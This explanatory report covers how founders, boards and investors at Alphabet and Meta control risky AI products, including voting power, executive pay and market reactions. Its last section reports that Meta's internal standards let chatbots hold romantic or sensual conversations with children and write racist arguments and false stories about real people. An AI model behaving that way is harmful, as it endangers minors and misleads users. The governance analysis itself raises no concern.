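# Shareholder and board oversight of risky AI products at Alphabet and Meta

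## Who has the final say over AI products at Alphabet and Meta?

Alphabet and Meta are American technology companies that earn most of their money from advertising and spend a growing share of it on artificial intelligence. Alphabet owns Google, which runs the search engine, YouTube, a cloud computing business and the Gemini family of AI models. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta (2026) announced the first model from its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, along with its results for the first quarter of 2026. Both companies put their models into products that billions of people already use, so a badly designed AI feature can reach many people quickly.

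Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control Alphabet, and Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls Meta. The founders hold most of the votes at their companies despite owning a minority of the shares, because most of their shares carry ten votes each, while publicly traded shares carry one vote or none.

An AI product can harm its users or other people and expose the company to lawsuits and fines. A highly capable model can also create other dangers, such as helping with cyberattacks. Formally, executives decide how to handle these risks, directors can overrule or dismiss the executives, and shareholders can replace the directors. But at Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold the votes needed to replace directors, and Meta's founder is also its chief executive.

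### What executives, directors and shareholders each decide

Alphabet and Meta are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts the management of a company under the direction of its board. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and other senior officers, who run the business from day to day. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) and Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) both state that executive officers serve at the board's discretion. Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and all its shareholders.

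Shareholders cannot give orders to the officers. At both companies, they elect the directors each year and approve or reject mergers and changes to the charter (the company's founding document) that the board proposes. They also vote on a few recurring matters, such as the choice of auditor. A shareholder who wants a vote on something else can submit a resolution, called a shareholder proposal. These are usually advisory, so the board may disregard them even if they pass. A shareholder who thinks the directors have broken their duties can bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf against its directors or officers. Any money recovered goes to the company.

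Alphabet's shareholders do not ordinarily vote on whether Google should release a particular model, and they did not in June 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, lists fourteen items on that month's ballot: the election of ten directors, the auditor, extra shares for the employee stock plan, an advisory vote on executive pay, and ten shareholder proposals. It counts four of the proposals as explicitly about AI. Three requested reports, on water use, misinformation and training data, and the fourth requested that the board write AI oversight into a committee's charter.

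The AI decisions that matter for risk fall at different heights in the company:

- **Release.** Somebody has to judge whether a model or feature is ready, which users get it, and whether teenagers are among them.
- **Training data.** The company chooses whose posts, photographs, searches or conversations its models learn from.
- **Safeguards.** These cover what a chatbot refuses to do, how much testing comes before launch, and what happens when the tests go badly.
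- **Spending.** Data centres, chips and researchers cost enough that the board takes a direct part.

Each board met eight times in 2025, so executives have to settle most questions in the first three groups. The boards are more involved in spending. In a letter to shareholders, Robert Kimmitt, Meta's senior independent director, described the board's oversight of investment in AI talent, frontier models and infrastructure, including large financial transactions. Alphabet's capital expenditure rose 74% in 2025, to $91.4 billion. A board that approves budgets of this size has, to some degree, committed the company to AI products before anyone decides on a particular product.

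### The share classes and the arithmetic of control

Both companies have dual-class shares, meaning some shares carry more votes than others. Class A shares carry one vote each and trade on the stock exchange. Class B shares carry ten votes each and do not trade. The founders hold nearly all of the Class B shares at Meta and about 90% at Alphabet. Alphabet also has Class C shares, which trade publicly and have a claim on profits but no vote. The table shows the position in April 2026, with Meta's percentages calculated from its share counts.

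| Class | Shares in existence | Votes per share | Share of all shares | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet Class A | 5,824 million | 1 | 48.1% | 41.1% |
| Alphabet Class B | 836 million | 10 | 6.9% | 58.9% |
| Alphabet Class C | 5,456 million | 0 | 45.0% | 0% |
| Meta Class A | 2,196 million | 1 | 86.5% | 39.1% |
| Meta Class B | 342 million | 10 | 13.5% | 60.9% |

A shareholder with slightly more than one eleventh of a company's shares, about 9.1%, has a majority of the votes if those shares carry ten votes each and all the others carry one. In a company with eleven shares, for example, a single ten-vote share has as many votes as the other ten shares combined.

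Non-voting shares lower the figure further. Add eleven of them to the same company and the votes are still tied, but the ten-vote share is now one share in twenty-two, or 4.5% of the total. In general, if a fraction *c* of all shares has no vote, the ten-vote shares command a majority once their own fraction *b* satisfies

*b* > (1 − *c*) / 11.

At Alphabet, *c* is 45%, so the threshold is 5.0%, and Class B is above that at 6.9%. Meta's threshold would become 4.5% under its 2026 plan to give every shareholder one non-voting share for each share held.

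Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes by himself. In April 2026 he had 60.8% of the votes and, by the same share counts, 13.5% of the shares. *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) gives similar figures, about 13% of Meta's value and 61% of its votes. His voting percentage changes slightly with the share count, and *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) put it at 60.6% in November.

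Page and Brin jointly control Alphabet. In April 2026 Page held 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, so they have a majority together (52.7%) but not individually. Their ten-vote shares make up only 6.2% of all Alphabet shares, though that figure leaves out any Class C shares they own. Together they are a controlling shareholder, the legal term for a person or group with enough votes to elect the board and decide almost any shareholder vote. If they voted against each other, the holders of the remaining 47.3% would decide the outcome, and most of those votes belong to outside shareholders, meaning everyone other than the founders and other insiders. Outside shareholders could not gain a deciding vote this way at Meta. The largest outside holder that either company lists, the asset manager BlackRock, has 2.5% of the votes at Alphabet and 2.8% at Meta.

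Founders can lose this kind of control gradually by selling shares. When Zuckerberg sells a Class B share, it becomes a Class A share, which has one vote instead of ten. If nothing else changed, he could still sell about 110 million of his 342 million Class B shares, nearly a third, before his votes fell to half of the total.

Paying employees in shares also gradually reduces Mark Zuckerberg's voting power at Meta, but it doesn't reduce the founders' voting power at Alphabet. Meta has paid its staff in Class A shares, which carry one vote each. About 115.6 million share awards were outstanding at the end of 2025. If they had all turned into shares at once, Zuckerberg's share of the votes would have fallen from 60.8% to roughly 59.6%. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, which carry no votes, so each grant reduces the founders' share of the profits but not their share of the votes.

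Alphabet's board says the arrangement provides long-term stability and the flexibility to lead in a competitive industry, and Meta's board says it lets directors and managers concentrate on the long term. This argument has some merit for AI, where the spending comes years before the profits and nervous shareholders might cut research, including safety research. But the arrangement also protects a founder who wants to release a product that most other shareholders would hold back.

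### What a majority of votes allows

The most important power is electing directors, and neither founder group needs other shareholders' support to do it. Alphabet also does not permit cumulative voting, which lets small shareholders win a seat by giving all their votes to one candidate. In June 2026, Alphabet shareholders cast about 12.4 billion votes on each contested item, counting abstentions. Class B shares carry 8.4 billion votes, so a nominee backed by every Class B holder starts with about 68% of the vote.

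Neither company publishes its results by share class, so analysts usually estimate how outside shareholders voted by assuming that all insiders followed the board's recommendation and subtracting their shares. The estimate depends on that assumption, which seems fair for Alphabet because two sitting directors hold most of the Class B shares. The board's chair, John Hennessy, had the weakest result in 2026, with 85.0% officially and an estimated 53.8% without Class B, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. All ten nominees would also have won on the estimate, but this is weak evidence that outside shareholders were satisfied, since only ten people stood for the ten seats.

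Majority control also lets the founders block shareholder proposals. With 2026 turnout, a proposal that every Class B holder opposed could have won at most about 32% of the vote, even if every other participating shareholder had supported it. The founders can also refuse any takeover. In a company with widely spread ownership, managers who do badly risk being replaced by a buyer who acquires the shares. Managers at Alphabet and Meta don't face that risk unless the founders choose to sell.

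Unless a company's charter forbids it, Delaware law lets shareholders with enough votes act by signing a written consent, which is quicker than voting at a meeting. Zuckerberg used this power on October 20, 2026, when seven of his holding companies, with 56.1% of the votes between them, approved a new charter that creates the non-voting shares. The change required no other shareholder approval. In its *Information Statement* (2026), filed the next day, Meta told the other shareholders that no meeting would take place and asked them not to send proxies.

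Voting power also limits a board's authority over a founder. Meta's directors could legally order Zuckerberg to withdraw a chatbot, or dismiss him as chief executive if he refused. But Delaware law lets whoever holds a majority of the votes remove the directors of an annually elected board without giving a reason, and Zuckerberg could do so before the next annual meeting. Alphabet's directors can dismiss their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who has less than 1% of the votes, provided that Page and Brin go along with it. Neither founder has held an executive office since December 2019, so they formally influence AI products through the board.

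A majority shareholder cannot change the charter unless the board adopts the change first, and Zuckerberg's written consent followed a board resolution. He also cannot use his votes to take other shareholders' money, because directors and controlling shareholders can be sued over a deal that favours the controller. These limits protect shareholders' property, but they do much less for users harmed by a product unless the harm also threatens the company.

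Even if Zuckerberg lost his voting majority, outside shareholders would not gain control of Meta's board quickly. Under the charter in force in April 2026, once Class B shares carry less than half the votes, the board automatically splits into three groups, with only one up for election each year. Outsiders would therefore need two annual elections to replace most of the directors. Meta acknowledges that this arrangement may delay or prevent a change of control.

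### The two boards

Alphabet's board has ten members. Three are Page, Brin and Pichai, and the company classes the other seven as independent, meaning they are not employed by the company and have no material business ties to it. Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford University, has been chair since 2018. The other independent directors include Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and Roger Ferguson, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Two have served almost since the founding, the investor Ram Shriram since 1998 and the venture capitalist John Doerr since 1999. Doerr has 1.6% of the votes through a family trust, more than any other director except the founders.

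Zuckerberg is both Meta's chief executive and the chair of its board. Meta nominated twelve directors for the May 2026 annual meeting and classes all of them except Zuckerberg as independent. They include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a director since 2008; Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; and Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship. To counterbalance Zuckerberg's dual role, the independent directors choose a lead director from among themselves each year. The current lead is Kimmitt, a lawyer and former US ambassador to Germany, who can put items on the board's agenda and call special meetings on his own authority.

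Meta is a "controlled company" under the rules of the Nasdaq stock exchange, so it does not need a majority of independent directors, but it chooses to have one. A director can be labelled independent and still be a friend of the founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee that recommends new directors, was chief financial officer of his philanthropic organisation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, from 2017 to 2019. Meta also paid three directors' companies (Stripe, the Ultimate Fighting Championship and Dropbox) for services. The board considered these payments and concluded that they did not interfere with the directors' judgment. That may be true, but outsiders cannot tell from the label. Zuckerberg, who holds 61% of the votes, is also the person best placed to reward or punish a director's independence.

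### Advertising revenue and the meaning of "dominant"

Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was $402.8 billion. Google Search and related services accounted for $224.5 billion of it, YouTube advertising for $40.4 billion, and the advertisements that Google places on other companies' sites and apps for $29.8 billion. Together they brought in $294.7 billion, or 73% of revenue, down from nearly 76% the year before. Their share is falling because other businesses are growing faster, above all Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells access to AI models. Google Cloud brought in 14.6% of revenue.

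Meta has no comparable second business. Its revenue in 2025 was $201.0 billion, and advertising has supplied nearly all of its revenue for years, including about 98% in 2024. Meta tells its shareholders that "our business model is ads so our services can be free".

Critics often call both companies dominant, a description with stronger legal support in Google's case. A federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In April 2025 another, Leonie Brinkema, ruled against it over advertising technology, the software that sells and places advertisements across the web. Neither ruling led to a breakup. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complained that both judges had found the company guilty of serious offences and left it with its competitive weapons. He describes the outcome accurately, but he is an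 interested party because he works at the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group that filed briefs on the government's side. Brinkema's decision, which became public in full in September 2026, does order Google to open up its advertising technology. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported that the Justice Department welcomed that part and left open a possible appeal over the rest.

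Both the government and Google have appealed the search ruling, and the monopoly finding could still be overturned. According to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), the government wants the appeals court to uphold that finding and to stop Google from sharing its search advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google wants the verdict overturned, and MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports the company's argument that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

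Meta won the case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, which had sued to undo the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had not proved that Meta holds a monopoly in social networking today, given the competition from TikTok and YouTube. The agency appealed in January 2026. Calling Meta dominant therefore refers to its size. An average of 3.58 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in December 2025.

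The monopoly findings against Google concern search and advertising technology, and no court has extended them to AI models. The cases matter for control of AI mainly because a forced sale would have removed part of Google's advertising business, and the money it makes, from the founders' control. US enforcers are "now 0-3" in trying to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. For now, the same few people control both the advertising revenue and the AI laboratories it funds.

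## What do founders, executives and investors gain or lose from a risky AI product?

An AI developer with no other business has to persuade investors to pay for each new generation of models, and the investors can refuse or set conditions. For a long time, Alphabet and Meta could skip that step because advertising profit covered the cost. Alphabet's operations generated $164.7 billion of cash in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, and the company spent a little over half of it on capital expenditure. Google Services, the division that includes search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $139.4 billion, about ten times that of Google Cloud.

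Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculated that Alphabet's capital expenditure of $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 equalled 121% of its operating cash flow. The company borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reported that Meta also spent more cash than it took in that quarter. Meta's need for outside capital is one reason for the planned non-voting shares.

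The new investors gain little say over products. Lenders have no vote, and anyone who buys new shares joins a company where the founders already hold a majority of the votes. But a company that expects to keep selling shares and bonds has a reason to keep investors hopeful about AI. It also has to pay its bills whether or not its models are ready, and data centres earn nothing if they stand idle while a model goes through more testing. Alphabet's commitments came to $1.08 trillion in October 2026, and some of them run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

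### The threat from AI assistants

Google earns most of its search revenue when people click advertisements beside the results. An AI assistant that answers a question directly may leave people with no reason to look at the results. Investors sold Alphabet shares heavily on May 7, 2025, after an Apple executive, Eddy Cue, testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time and attributed the fall to AI. Google replied that its total searches were still growing.

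Google has a reason to hurry that a start-up doesn't. If it holds back an unreliable assistant while competitors release theirs, it could lose the business that pays for everything else, whereas a start-up that holds one back loses a business it doesn't yet have.

So far the revenue figures do not show that loss. Google's search revenue rose 12% in the third quarter of 2026, to $63.4 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Sundar Pichai said that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years, thanks to AI, and that the Gemini app had reached a billion users. Pichai has an interest in presenting AI as good for search, but paid clicks also rose by 8%, and advertisers paid 4% more for each one. Only the 14% fall in advertisements Google showed on other companies' sites fits the pessimistic story. It could mean that fewer people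 visit those sites once an AI summary has answered their question, though there are other possible explanations.

Meta's exposure is different because it sells advertisers people's time and attention. When people talk to another company's chatbot, they have less time for Instagram. Meta therefore gains from having its own assistant inside its apps, even before the assistant earns money directly.

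### Advertising inside the conversation

Both companies have begun to connect AI conversations to advertising. Google has shown advertisements in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, since 2024. In October 2025 Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements they see in its apps. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or political views to choose advertisements. Itginitially left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Motley Fool's *Can Meta Platforms Reach a $9 Trillion Valuation in 5 Years?* (2026) lists earning money from the chatbot itself among Meta's growth strategies.

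Advertising can make long chatbot conversations more profitable. If users pay a flat monthly fee, each extra message uses computing power but brings in no extra revenue. With advertising, each extra message can make room for another advertisement or reveal something that helps to target one. The company then has a reason to build a chatbot that flatters people, plays an emotionally compelling character or ends each answer with an invitation to continue. These features can harm lonely or very young users.

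Companies that sell subscriptions also want users to come back, so they differ from advertising companies only in degree. And an incentive isn't evidence of what Meta's engineers actually did. But safety and revenue already conflict in Meta's older products. In *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), Proxy Impact, a firm that campaigns on shareholder proposals, argued that redesigning Meta's apps to protect minors could reduce engagement, limit the data Meta collects and make its advertising less precise. The firm was asking shareholders to support its own proposal, so it had a reason to stress the danger. Still, Meta depends so heavily on advertising that the direction of the effect is hard to dispute.

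### Executive pay

In March 2026 Meta gave stock options to its top executives for the first time since it went public in 2012. An option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth something only if the market price rises above that price. A Meta spokesperson said the options were for leaders responsible for the company's "most consequential and strategic bets", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Offers Top Execs Stock Options for First Time Since IPO* (2026).

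The options' fixed prices range from $1,116 to $3,727 a share. Meta's shares stood at $593 when it announced the options, so the share price had to rise 88% before even those with the lowest fixed price paid anything, Dey and Paul reported for Reuters. Chen and Yu (2026) report in *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* that three of the executives could each receive up to $921 million from options and ordinary share awards together if the shares reached the top price. They point out that the comparable awards at the carmaker Tesla also required operational milestones, while Meta's depend only on the company's market value.

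The options pay out only if Meta's share price rises a lot, and they pay nothing whether it ends at $900 or $300. An executive with only options would therefore choose a gamble that might triple or ruin the share price over a safe plan that would raise it by a third. Ordinary share awards discourage such gambles because they lose value when the price falls. The three executives each received 79,324 of these shares, worth about $47 million at the March price, so they would also lose money in a disaster.

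Meta's cash bonuses leave a little room to reward safety. Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists four company priorities for 2025, including to "make progress on societal issues related to our business". None of the four had a target or a fixed weight. The board's pay committee cited revenue, the number of users, new wearable devices and the hiring of AI researchers to explain why it paid 115% of the standard bonus. The bonuses were between $2.3 million and $2.8 million each, so even a strict safety condition would have put little money at stake compared with the options.

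Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could receive up to $692 million over three years, according to *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai’s new $692 million compensation package* (Munis, 2026). Of that, up to $252 million depends on how Alphabet's return to shareholders compares with that of other large American companies, and up to $350 million depends on the value of two subsidiaries, the driverless-car company Waymo and the drone-delivery company Wing. Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes no safety condition on any part of the award.

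Because Pichai's result depends on how Alphabet compares with other companies, it would stay the same if a reckless race between AI developers damaged all large companies equally, but it would improve if Alphabet got ahead. The Waymo part of his pay probably encourages more caution, because a serious crash is visible and people can trace it to the company. General Motors' driverless-car company, Cruise, lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and General Motors gave up on its robotaxis a year later. Harm from a chatbot is usually slower and harder to trace, so a measure based on market value reflects less of it.

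Alphabet's pay programme won 80.75% of the official vote in June 2026 but only an estimated 40.7% excluding shares that carry ten votes each, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. The next vote on pay is due in 2029. Some investors want Alphabet and Meta to tie pay to safety.

Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 and no share awards. Meta repeated in October 2026 that his existing shares sufficiently align his interests with those of other shareholders. That is partly true, and the degree of alignment can be calculated.

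### The gap between votes and ownership

Suppose Meta is considering a project with an expected cost to shareholders of $10 billion. Zuckerberg owns 13.4% of the shares (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*), so he would bear $1.34 billion of the loss and the other shareholders would bear $8.66 billion. If the project brings him benefits worth more than $1.34 billion that the other shareholders don't share, he gains by going ahead, and they can't outvote him.

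Two law professors, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, put this into a general form. Call the founder's fraction of the shares *α*, the loss to the whole company Δ*V*, and the founder's private benefit *B*. The founder gains from the project when

*α* × Δ*V* < *B*, or equivalently Δ*V* < *B* / *α*.

As *α* gets smaller, the founder will accept larger losses for the same private benefit. The 25% and 5% rows below are Bebchuk and Kastiel's example, and the other rows use the same formula.

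| Controller's stake | Controller's part of a $10 billion loss | Largest company loss that a $100 million private benefit outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 25% | $2.5 billion | $400 million |
| 13.4% (Zuckerberg) | $1.34 billion | $746 million |
| 6.2% (Page and Brin's ten-vote shares) | $620 million | $1.6 billion |
| 5% | $500 million | $2 billion |

Page and Brin's real stake is larger if they also own non-voting shares. Zuckerberg's stake could become smaller, because he will be able to sell some of his new non-voting shares without giving up votes.

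The formula doesn't specify the kind of private benefit. Bebchuk and Kastiel discuss deals between the company and the founder's other businesses, keeping the job of chief executive, and the satisfaction of running a larger company. With AI, the founder might also gain prestige from building the most capable system first. Ordinary perks are far too small to matter at this scale. Meta spent about $25.1 million on Zuckerberg's personal security, according to Fortune (2026), and a private benefit of that size would outweigh his share of a company loss only up to about $187 million.

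The gap could explain why a founder would spend too much on AI, since the founder gets the prestige and other shareholders pay most of the bill. It is less useful for explaining why a company would carelessly release a chatbot too early. If Meta does this and makes money from it, Zuckerberg gets 13.4% of the gain, in proportion to his shares like every other shareholder. In that case the founder and the other shareholders may want the same thing, and the people who lose are outside the company.

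### Harm to people outside the company

Suppose instead that a new AI feature would add $10 billion to Meta's value and cause $40 billion of harm to others, for which Meta would pay no compensation. Other listed companies would bear $15 billion of the harm, perhaps through fraud or cyberattacks, and individuals and public services would bear the remaining $25 billion.

Zuckerberg gains $1.34 billion from the feature, and an investor who owns 3% of Meta and nothing else gains $300 million. An investor who owns 3% of every listed company also gains $300 million on Meta but loses $450 million on the others, so of the three, only this one has a financial reason to want the feature dropped. Even this investor ignores the $25 billion in losses to people rather than companies. Diversified investors therefore have a stronger financial reason to object to products that enable cyberattacks, which cost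 businesses money, than to a chatbot that harms teenagers.

Diversified investors also have less reason to want the companies to race. An investor who owns shares in both Alphabet and Meta gains little when Google takes users from Meta, and rushing out an unsafe product to win those users only adds risk. Economists have long worried that, for the same reason, shared owners may prefer higher prices and weaker competition.

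Most diversified investors hold their shares through index funds, and the fund managers who vote those shares collect a small fee whatever happens. A manager who campaigned against Meta would pay the full cost and keep almost none of the benefit. Diversified investors also own the chipmakers and power companies that profit from AI spending, so some will want more of that spending.

There is some evidence that shareholders care about these harms. *Technology governance shareholder activism*, a study of annual meetings at fifty large technology companies, predicts that shareholders will prefer technologies that are less harmful to society than those executives prefer. It found that proposals to steer technology towards less social risk grew rapidly from 2015 and made up a fifth of all shareholder proposals by 2024. But a proposal shows only what the shareholder who filed it wants. None of the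 four AI proposals at Alphabet in June 2026 won a majority, even on the estimate that excludes shares carrying ten votes each.

Shill (2023), a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues that dual-class shares harm society as well as investors, and calls Google and Facebook "human beings in the guise of corporations". If courts or regulators made Meta pay for the $40 billion of harm, the feature would lose money for every shareholder, including the founder, so other shareholders would not need to outvote him.

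### The case for and against founder control

Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that a founder with a small stake and most of the votes is disciplined neither by the threat of dismissal, as the managers of a widely owned company are, nor by bearing most of the cost of a mistake, as an owner of most of the shares would be. They regard a stake below 15%, such as Zuckerberg's, as small, and they cite studies that link a wide gap between votes and ownership to lower company value. They also disclose that Bebchuk submitted an expert report in a lawsuit over Facebook's 2016 attempt to create non-voting shares.

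Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, also law professors, defended founder control in a 2016 article, *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*. A founder may see value in a project that outsiders can't verify. If investors can dismiss the founder, they may end the project after two bad years, even though it would have paid off in the fifth. Investors may therefore do better by giving up that power in exchange for part of the profit. Unlike a private benefit, the profit from a successful vision goes to all shareholders in proportion to what they own. Investors also knew about the founders' extra votes when they bought Google's or Facebook's shares.

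Supporters of founder control can cite successes such as Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway, Michael Dell at Dell, and Page and Brin, all mentioned by Fortune (2026), but that list leaves out founders who used the same control to ruin a company. Bebchuk and Kastiel also argue that a founder's special insight tends to fade over time, while the costs of keeping the founder in charge rise. Google went public in 2004 and Facebook in 2012. In *Controllers Unbound* (2026), Bebchuk and Kastiel add that Delaware has recently loosened its limits on controlling shareholders. They expect this to increase controllers' private benefits and cost other investors even more.

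Zuckerberg's record supports both sides. In October 2022, an investor asked him to limit spending on the "metaverse", his plan for virtual worlds, and to cut capital expenditure, which was set to grow mostly because of AI. He kept spending heavily on virtual reality, and four years later Meta was moving money from that unprofitable division to AI. The investor looks right about the metaverse. But Meta's AI investments improved its advertising, and its revenue grew 26% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so Zuckerberg may have judged AI spending better than the investor did.

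A founder's control can also protect safety work, such as a six-month delay for testing, from impatient shareholders. It would equally protect a founder who closed the safety team. Goshen and Hamdani's argument is about profits that outsiders fail to see, so it gives no particular reason to expect founders to be careful about harm to the public. I expect control to matter most for safety work where a founder already cares about a particular danger, but clear public examples of a founder at either company using control to protect such work are hard to find.

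### The share price as a check

Other shareholders can't outvote Zuckerberg, but he can lose money if Meta's share price falls. The price also affects the value of the shares Meta pays its staff with and the terms on which it can raise capital. If investors sold a company's shares whenever it released something dangerous, the fall in price might restrain a founder who controls the vote. The table shows some large share-price movements connected with AI or heavy spending.

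| Date | News | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| October 27, 2022 | Meta's profit falls and it plans more spending | −25% |
| February 8, 2023 | Google's advertisement for its Bard chatbot contains an error | −8% |
| February 26, 2024 | Google has paused Gemini's pictures of people | −4% |
| May 7, 2025 | An Apple executive reports fewer Safari searches | −7% |
| October 30, 2025 | Meta raises its spending plans | −11% |
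| October 21, 2026 | Meta reports results, hours after a $25 billion privacy penalty | +5% in evening trading |
| October 28, 2026 | Alphabet misses forecasts while its spending doubles | −10% in evening trading |

Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its chatbot, Bard, wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Investors seem to have reacted more to Google being slow than to the mistake. Microsoft had presented its own chatbot the day before, and investors already feared that Google was behind. When an independent researcher found errors in Microsoft's demonstration a few days later, Microsoft's shares had no comparable fall. Google had kept an earlier conversational model, LaMDA, from general release, partly because it worried about its reputation, but it opened Bard to the public six weeks after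 Alphabet's shares fell.

The fall in Alphabet's share price in February 2024 looks more like a penalty for a faulty product. Gemini had produced historically absurd pictures, including racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers, and Google stopped it from generating images of people. But much of the worry was still about whether Google could compete in AI.

Investors have had their clearest effect on costs. On October 24, 2022, Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter Capital published an open letter asking Meta to cut staff costs by a fifth, reduce capital expenditure by $5 billion a year, and limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. Meta announced higher spending two days later, and its shares fell by a quarter. On November 9 it laid off more than 11,000 people, about 13% of its staff. Another investor, TCI, wrote to Alphabet that month asking it to reduce Waymo's losses and employ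 fewer people, and Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023.

Gerstner could not force the cuts, and Zuckerberg may have been planning them already. The fall in the share price probably persuaded him more than the letter did. Investors rewarded the change, and Meta's shares nearly tripled in 2023. None of this made Meta's products safer, and cost cuts can affect safety staff as easily as other employees.

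Investors do not punish all AI spending. When Meta's shares fell 11% one day in October 2025, Alphabet's rose, although it had also raised its spending plans. Alphabet's cloud business was already selling AI to customers, while Meta had less to show for its spending. Meta had also reported a tax charge of almost $16 billion. A year later, Alphabet's growing cloud revenue no longer protected it. Its shares fell more than 10% in evening trading (Love and Alba, *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall*, 2026), a paper loss of roughly $410 billion. Revenue and adjusted earnings had both missed forecasts, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), so spending was not the only possible cause.

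Meta's third quarter of 2026 is the best recent test of whether investors punish companies for harm. A $10 billion settlement with state attorneys general over the safety of young users helped cut Meta's operating margin from 40% to 20%. On the day Meta reported its results, a New Mexico judge also ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. Meta plans to appeal. Its shares still rose more than 5% that evening, which Gerut attributed to revenue growth and new AI tools.

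That rise doesn't prove that investors ignored the penalty, because the news had come out hours earlier and they may already have reacted to it. The shares fell about 6% the next day, according to StockStory's *Why Meta (META) shares are getting obliterated today* (2026), but shares in several other technology companies fell too. Any reaction to the penalty is hard to detect partly because it was small relative to Meta's value of about $1.7 trillion. A $10 billion settlement came to roughly 0.6% of that, less than the shares often move in a day for no clear reason.

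## Who approved Meta's chatbot rules for children, and what changed them?

Meta's decisions about chatbots and children are unusually well documented, because a journalist obtained the company's internal rules and a state attorney general obtained messages between its staff. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the rules, which allowed romantic conversations with children. According to the messages, Mark Zuckerberg made some of the larger choices himself, such as refusing to let parents switch the chatbots off. Meta removed the passages about romance after a reporter asked about them, and five months later it stopped teenagers from using some of the chatbots.

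The decisions concerned two kinds of chatbot. Meta AI is the general assistant built into Meta's apps. AI characters, also called companions, play a persona such as a friend or a romantic partner, and users can create their own.

### The internal standards

Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (August 14, 2025) described a document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic.

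Under these standards, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters story carried by Global News, reported that a chatbot could praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old in affectionate terms but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reported that a chatbot also could not describe sexual actions to a child during role-play. Whoever wrote these limits had considered how far such conversations with children could go, so the permission was probably not a mistake.

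According to the document, the staff who approved it included Meta's chief ethicist. The departments that a company would normally rely on to catch such a problem had therefore reviewed it. The standards described tolerable answers, not necessarily "ideal or even preferable" ones. They are good evidence of what Meta permitted and weaker evidence of how often its chatbots talked to children this way.

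Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He said Meta's policies already prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had flagged. One allowed the assistant to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Another allowed it to write false stories about living people if it added a disclaimer. Meta also declined to show Reuters the revised document, so outsiders could not check the new rules for children.

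### Staff objections and Zuckerberg's decisions

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 over Facebook and Instagram. The case was not originally about chatbots. Torrez won access to Meta's chatbot records at a hearing on November 7, 2025, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). Meta had argued that producing them was "entirely infeasible" so close to the trial.

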